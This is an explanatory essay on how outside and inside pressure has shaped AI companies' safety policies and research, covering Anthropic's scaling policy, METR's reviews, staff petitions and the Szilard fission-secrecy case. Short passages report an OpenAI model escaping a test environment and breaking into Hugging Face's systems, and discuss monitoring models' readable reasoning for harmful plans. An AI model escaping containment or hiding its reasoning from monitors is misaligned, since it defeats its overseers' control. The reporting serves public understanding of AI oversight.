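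### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's promise was more detailed and lasted longer. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules for dangerous capabilities. If tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea.

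The company has revised the policy eight times since:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Longest gap between rounds of tests rises from three months to six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Separate thresholds for AI that automates junior research and AI that greatly speeds up progress |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause dropped, regular risk reports and a safety roadmap added |
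| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The early versions changed what the company built. In its explanation of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It put these and other new safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic might have built the classifiers without a policy, since a model that helped a terrorist would also badly damage its business, but a public deadline probably made the work harder to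 postpone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

Anthropic loosened several of its rules around the time they began to constrain it. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy doubled the time allowed. The company also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to cover in the same month that the standard took effect.

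The third case is more important. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but added that this was becoming difficult to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model meets if it doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, if computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring two such years of progress, or 81-fold.

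Anthropic gave reasons for all three changes. It said rushing tests made them worse, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. It also published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided the old threshold didn't require a full case. Even so, anyone who had worked to get one of these rules into the policy would have had to keep defending it as it became harder to comply with.

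Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. The company said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest standards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also think the old rules created a perverse incentive for the company to find that it hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one would require it to stop.

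In place of the pause, Anthropic has a public list of safety goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and doesn't treat as binding. Some of these goals direct research, and it has met several. It started unconventional security projects by April 2026. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chooses and grades its own goals, so it can avoid hard ones. But a campaigner who wants more of one kind of safety research may do better to get a modest project onto this list than to seek a sweeping promise about a future emergency. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could go further by committing to minimum staffing or spending for its goals.

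### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also asked many companies for the same promise at once. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying what level of risk from its models would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level, but the agreement had no penalties for breaking these promises.

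Williams and Freund counted 12 companies that had published frameworks of this kind by early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit in Seoul, which leaves nine that the summit could have brought about. That is still a lot for one meeting, since a campaigner working company by company would have needed years to get as far.

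In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even the better frameworks left out measures that a competitor had already promised.

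Companies have also been slow to do what they promised. xAI published a draft for the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and released it in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Neither side could prove its case, because the commitments don't say exactly when a company must publish its test results.

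Publishing a framework takes a company little effort, and this part of the Seoul agreement has become more secure since 2024 because California, New York and the European Union now require it of the largest developers. No similar requirement backs the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

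### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Sutskever's case shows how much depends on whether a persuaded leader stays in power. Anthropic's formal rules on this are now public because the company filed to sell its shares on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Public investors get one vote for each ordinary share.

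The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders lose their majority if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no special focus on AI safety.

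The trust also has some direct say over safety. Under the current scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Both the board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create most of the danger anyway.

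An investor who wants Anthropic to do different research therefore has almost no formal power, however many shares they buy. Persuading the founders is more useful than persuading the leaders of most companies, because nobody outside their group can easily remove them, and a founder convinced today will probably still have a vote in five years. But a founder who later changes their mind back would be just as hard to remove. The trustees have less power for now, but they would matter more if the founders began to leave, and probably few people lobby them.

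### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page August 2026 edition, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, which shows that a company can fall short of a promise without knowing it.

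In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

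This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the criticism to appear, though readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher review.

A second review, in November, drew on much more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic heavily redacted the accompanying study of AI-driven acceleration, and told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible,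 but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on the most important points.

Some critics think this trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and shares a building with some of their employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Even a fully independent auditor would have no agreed standard to apply.

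So far the reviews have mainly affected documents. For example, after METR commented on an earlier report in February 2026, Anthropic sent it a revised draft, and METR (2026) expected the public version to reflect the changes. A better report doesn't redirect research by itself, but it can give employees and trustees an argument that doesn't depend on their own word, which might help insiders who already want better monitoring. Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should make it easier for them to tell whether the company acts on their criticism.

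### Protests and lawsuits

People with no access to a company can try to put pressure on it by protesting. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, after deciding that a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Transformer describes the attention that this and similar protests attracted, but gives no example of a company that changed its research because of them. Protest may work slowly, through voters and legislators, in which case the lack of a change at DeepMind the following month would not show that the strike had failed.

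A court order would have a more direct effect. Claims Journal reported that non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger. If they won, the ruling would bind all five companies, and no executive could reverse it, although a higher court could.

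Lawsuits can also push the other way. In September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Neither suit appears to have changed any company's research yet, but the September suit could make lawyers nervous about the cooperation that many safety proposals require.

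### Rivals and shared rules

The usual objection to pressing a single company is that its rivals will take advantage. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. It said that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the means to do safety research.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to use a safeguard that costs $1 billion. Each values the safeguard's benefits, such as a lower chance of a disaster, at $2 billion. But a company that uses it while its rival doesn't also loses $3 billion in sales to that rival.

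| | Rival uses the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company uses it** | +$1 billion | −$2 billion |
| **Company doesn't** | +$3 billion | 0 |

The table gives the result for one company. Each company gains $1 billion if both use the safeguard, but each does better without it, whatever the other does. Persuading one chief executive to adopt the safeguard therefore costs that company $2 billion and benefits its competitor. A rule that covers both companies solves the problem if someone can detect cheating and the fine is more than $2 billion, because a company that dropped the safeguard would then earn less than the $1 billion it gets by keeping it. The Seoul commitments covered many companies but had neither inspections nor fines, so they would have failed in this example.

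Anthropic's current policy tries to avoid this problem with promises that depend on its rivals. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it will match their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. It also promises to hold back if it is clearly in the lead. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strict rules and relax them if others were lax, whereas it now starts with looser rules and tightens them if others are strict. If every company adopted the newer approach, they could all wait indefinitely for another company to tighten its rules first.

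The objection is weaker where safety gives a company a commercial advantage. Dario Amodei describes one way this can happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy and gives no figures, but his account fits the evidence that companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. If he is right, individual job decisions can put pressure on several companies at once.

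Amodei still wants binding rules for the whole industry, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A law covers more companies than one company's policy does and is usually harder to reverse, though it isn't permanent. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to share information about their most powerful models, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office 15 months later. The order lasted less time than Anthropic's promise to pause. An American law also doesn't bind the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, and shared rules reduce competitive pressure only from the companies they cover.

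Companies sometimes slow down without such rules. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that Anthropic's safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its promise to do something similar. The pause applies to releases, so Anthropic's researchers could in principle keep training new models and using them internally. The company's leaders can also end the pause themselves.

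## Cases of staff acting together inside AI companies

Amodei can end Anthropic's pause by himself, but he couldn't release a model if enough of his employees refused to work on it. Staff at AI companies have tried to use this power since 2018, mostly by signing letters. Some letters changed what executives did, but there is much less evidence that they changed what the companies researched.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

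In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, in which the US military used machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google employees began to learn of the work in early 2018, and by April more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the company's staff, and about a dozen resigned.

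On 1 June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Six days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google still intended to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, but the signatories had got most of what they wanted in about two months.

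The concession cost Google little. Its executives put the contract at $9 million, although it could have grown to $250 million a year according to leaked emails, and the company's annual revenue was over $100 billion. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google's role was almost completely replaceable, so the staff mainly changed who did the work.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, justified this by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The pledge still lasted nearly three times as long as Anthropic's promise to pause.

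Protest at Google had become less effective well before then. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. That was a similar share to 2018, but *TIME* reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. By then Google was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The number of signatures probably matters less than what a company stands to lose by agreeing.

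### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

The most successful staff letter in AI called for the return of a dismissed chief executive rather than for caution. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. By Monday most employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

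In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit strengthened the employees' voice. Microsoft could offer them salaries and processors, so they could have continued much of their work there, while the board would have been left with about 70 people. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, a sale that was unlikely to happen if the company collapsed. Anyone who privately agreed with the board would have stood out by not signing, so the 700 signatures probably overstate how united the staff were.

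The signatories didn't ask for any change in research, but they probably weakened OpenAI's main long-term safety project without meaning to. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he never went back to work. His absence seems to have left his Superalignment team without its strongest advocate when it needed processors.

### The right to warn

Seven months later, a much smaller group tried to make it safer for employees to speak up. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They wanted AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts.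 They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests that they feared punishment.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had also met part of the signatories' first demand before they published it. In late May, after Vox revealed that former staff could lose their shares under agreements not to criticise the company, OpenAI began releasing them from those agreements.

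A California law passed in September 2025 went further, protecting some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requiring those developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't give employees the broader right to warn the public. Legislators had many other reasons to act, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed. Even a full right to warn would affect research only if somebody used it and a manager or regulator acted on the warning.

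### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse the same uses, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* put the number at over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

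The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid "that the other will give in". As in the problem of the two companies and the $1 billion safeguard, a company that refuses a customer loses the business to a rival that doesn't. A letter signed by staff at both companies could help a little by showing each chief executive that the rival's staff would also object, but the letter was not binding.

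The companies did not act together. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own military agreement on 28 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI around that time. Altman said OpenAI's agreement respected both limits, so the company could argue that it had done what the signatories asked while taking on work Anthropic had refused.

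Anthropic's own researchers may have had more influence. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, though she gives no details. If so, they limited what even a sympathetic chief executive could concede. Their task was also easier, because they were holding leaders to a position those leaders had already taken in public. Like the Maven dispute, this one was about what customers may do with AI, and banning one use may barely change a company's research.

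### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* brought together staff from more companies and asked less of their employers. Its organisers published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

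*Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, and later rose to 1,386. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI employees contributed 394 signatures.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces the results:

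| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

If all 394 signatures were counted, OpenAI's share would be about 3.8 per cent. These shares are low partly because the companies also employ many salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and several founders of Anthropic, including Dario Amodei.

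OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, which gave it prestige but makes it hard to treat as pressure from staff on management. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause as early as 4 June, nearly eight weeks before its staff signed. An employee who signs a petition alongside the chief executive takes little risk, so the high share of signatories at Anthropic may reflect how safe staff felt signing as well as how worried they were.

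Individuals did contribute to the statement. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to the letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni. The word may have helped, since people who would never sign a call for a pause could support being able to slow down if necessary. thezvi thinks the statement was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was too weak, and objected that engineers wouldn't describe a bridge with a serious chance of collapsing as a promising way to improve commutes. Both could be right, since a stronger statement with 150 signatures might have been more honest about what its signatories feared but easier for the companies to ignore.

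John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, said the petition "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. It is the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, and could make later action easier even if the government never responds. Schulman also wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

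In September OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from breaking into computer systems, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The agreement may be useful, but it is much less than the international effort the signatories requested.

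### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's staff disagreed more clearly with Brockman. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections) that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. The group said they would give another $25 million in early 2026. Brockman called the donation personal, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

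*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's political views for employees. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible that the political group he had given money to had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The message became public on 30 September, when the *New York Times* reported it.

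Brockman's message is unusually good evidence that employees influenced his decision, because he told them that their distraction troubled him. But he had a reason to emphasise their feelings in a message to them. The second payment had missed its first-quarter deadline by then, so he may have been hesitating for months. In a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

Customers were angry too. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and that organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. Pledges are easy to make and the organisers had reason to publicise a large number, but an executive could hardly ignore it. Brockman's complaint that the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company" could refer to customers as much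 as to colleagues.

Some OpenAI employees announced in July that they would jointly give over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. Their plan can't have caused Brockman's decision, which he had announced to staff the month before, but it may have discouraged him from reversing it. If earlier complaints did stop the payment, complaining was far more effective than donating, because Leading the Future lost $25 million, about 125 times what the employees planned to give its rival.

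The group kept the Brockmans' first $25 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave it $50 million. Brockman's decision therefore reduced the total from these two sources from $100 million to $75 million. In October the group was still trying to influence at least 48 congressional races.

### The Illinois and California bills

OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. According to Curi, the company backed an Illinois bill that requires AI companies to be more transparent and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees claim some of the credit, but the company's spokesperson attributed the change mainly to what OpenAI was learning about its own technology.

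These explanations overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI learns what its technology can do mainly from its researchers, some of whom were also arguing for regulation. If their test results persuaded executives, the spokesperson and the employees are describing the same influence. But the employees are claiming too much if executives would have read the results the same way without hearing any arguments.

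One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official spoke well of the company as a partner. The first source's claim is useful evidence because the source evidently disliked the result and had no reason to flatter the staff. But people in Washington who are annoyed with a company may blame its employees because that is easier than accepting that its executives disagree with them.

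Political backlash may have moved the executives anyway. Sources close to the companies told Curi that as the public became more hostile to AI and safety incidents drew more attention, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it in their favour. The lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws also pressed the companies directly, calling on them in a September statement to work together on slowing development until safety could catch up (New York State Assembly, 2026). A company that endorses a bill shortly before it passes may be getting credit for supporting a law it could no longer stop.

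The safety incidents, the backlash and the staff's complaints all intensified in the same few months, so timing can't separate these explanations, but a comparison between companies might. Meta's employees provided only 62 of the first day's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, and thezvi noticed that SpaceX's AI division was missing from the list. If those companies came to support similar state bills as quickly as OpenAI did, politics would probably be the better explanation. Continued opposition would make staff pressure look more important, although the companies also have very different leaders.

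Staff most plausibly sped up and enlarged a change that was already under way. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, who are scarce enough that their leaving is a real threat. An executive who already expects regulation loses little by supporting a bill and may avoid some resignations. Staff would probably have got much less if they had demanded something that executives were sure would ruin the company.

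### Lobbying and research

None of this directly changed what OpenAI's researchers work on. Brockman's decision affected election spending. The state bills may affect research indirectly, for example if auditors find dangers that a company then has to study. But a company could support both bills without changing how many processors each project gets.

Signing a petition doesn't change a researcher's own work either. Keller Jordan, who developed the Muon optimiser, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although better optimisers speed up AI progress. So did Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and commented that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". This isn't hypocritical, because someone who thinks everyone should slow down together can reasonably expect to achieve nothing by slowing down alone. But the 1,386 signatories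 may not have changed any of their projects.

The best-documented changes in OpenAI's research that summer came from the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, Altman said it forced the company to pause its model training. Nolan reports that OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's safety work grew during 2026 partly because of the incident's aftermath. Earlier staff warnings about such risks may have made executives readier to act, but the company would have had to respond to a break-in at another firm whatever its employees had signed.

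Three OpenAI employees were working to keep AI models' reasoning readable, which is closer to influencing research direction. Today's models often write out their reasoning before answering, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Some designs would let models do more of that reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping the reasoning readable, and says he had the support of senior people at OpenAI. Such a commitment would rule out certain lines of research at several companies at once. Balesni lost his job before the companies made one.

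### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

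The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says she was accused of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

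Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information for a September article about OpenAI designs that would make models' reasoning harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They accept that the rules for working with outsiders were still developing during the investigation, but say they followed the rules in place at the time.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence it can't disclose without revealing more sensitive information or violating the former employees' privacy. The researchers' account is detailed and plausible, but they are the only source for much of it. Both sides could be partly right, if the company enforced a rule it had left vague while it needed the researchers' help. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, because Altman had promised on 12 September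 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The dismissals may affect other employees whatever the reason for them. Employees who don't know exactly which rule their three colleagues broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it, so they may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether or leave their names off the next petition. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would be an easy way to limit the damage even if the dismissals were entirely justified.

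Staff at a rival, Anthropic, had reacted quite differently a few weeks earlier, when Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Open support from colleagues is probably a better sign of how much dissent a company tolerates than its official policies are, at least while those colleagues keep their jobs.

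### The efforts nobody hears about

These cases make staff action look more successful than it is, because journalists are more likely to report a success than a failure. Suppose employees make 100 collective requests and ten succeed. If journalists report every success but only one failure in ten, readers will hear about ten successes and nine failures, so the success rate will appear to be over 50% instead of 10%.

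The bias also affects which requests people hear about. Political donations appear in public records, and a company's support for a bill has no effect unless the company announces it. Requests about research are usually technical and often confidential. If five engineers asked a research director to give a safety project another thousand processors, nobody outside the company would know whether the director agreed. Staff may therefore have more influence over research than the public cases suggest, or they may have tried many times and almost always failed.

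## Cases of individuals acting alone or leaving

A resignation or a refusal often leaves a public record, but a private request to a research director may not. One of the best-documented attempts by a single scientist to change what others did was in 1939, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues, a few at a time, not to publish results that could help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb.

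### Szilard and the fission papers

Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions for years. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien. In January 1939 he learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms and the reaction could sustain itself.

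Szilard was unemployed and living in New York. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a rival group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. In the letter itself, which survives among the papers of Joliot and Szilard, he asked for much less. He called the letter "merely a precaution", said that physicists in New York had reached no conclusion, and promised to send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that uranium does release neutrons.

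The campaign became serious only after that. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back while laboratories in four countries exchanged manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

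Joliot refused within about a week. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal had published before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart attributes it partly to a news release wrongly reporting that Americans had already announced the French discovery. Joliot's group also doubted that two refugees on the fringes of Columbia could get everyone to keep such an agreement. Joliot later wrote to Szilard that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

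The French also thought that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same experiment, when only the Columbia group was. They overestimated how replaceable they were, and this made publishing seem harmless. Their next paper, in April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard did better in 1940 with results that only one laboratory had. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon incorrectly, and the secrecy may have kept them from discovering their mistake. They gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

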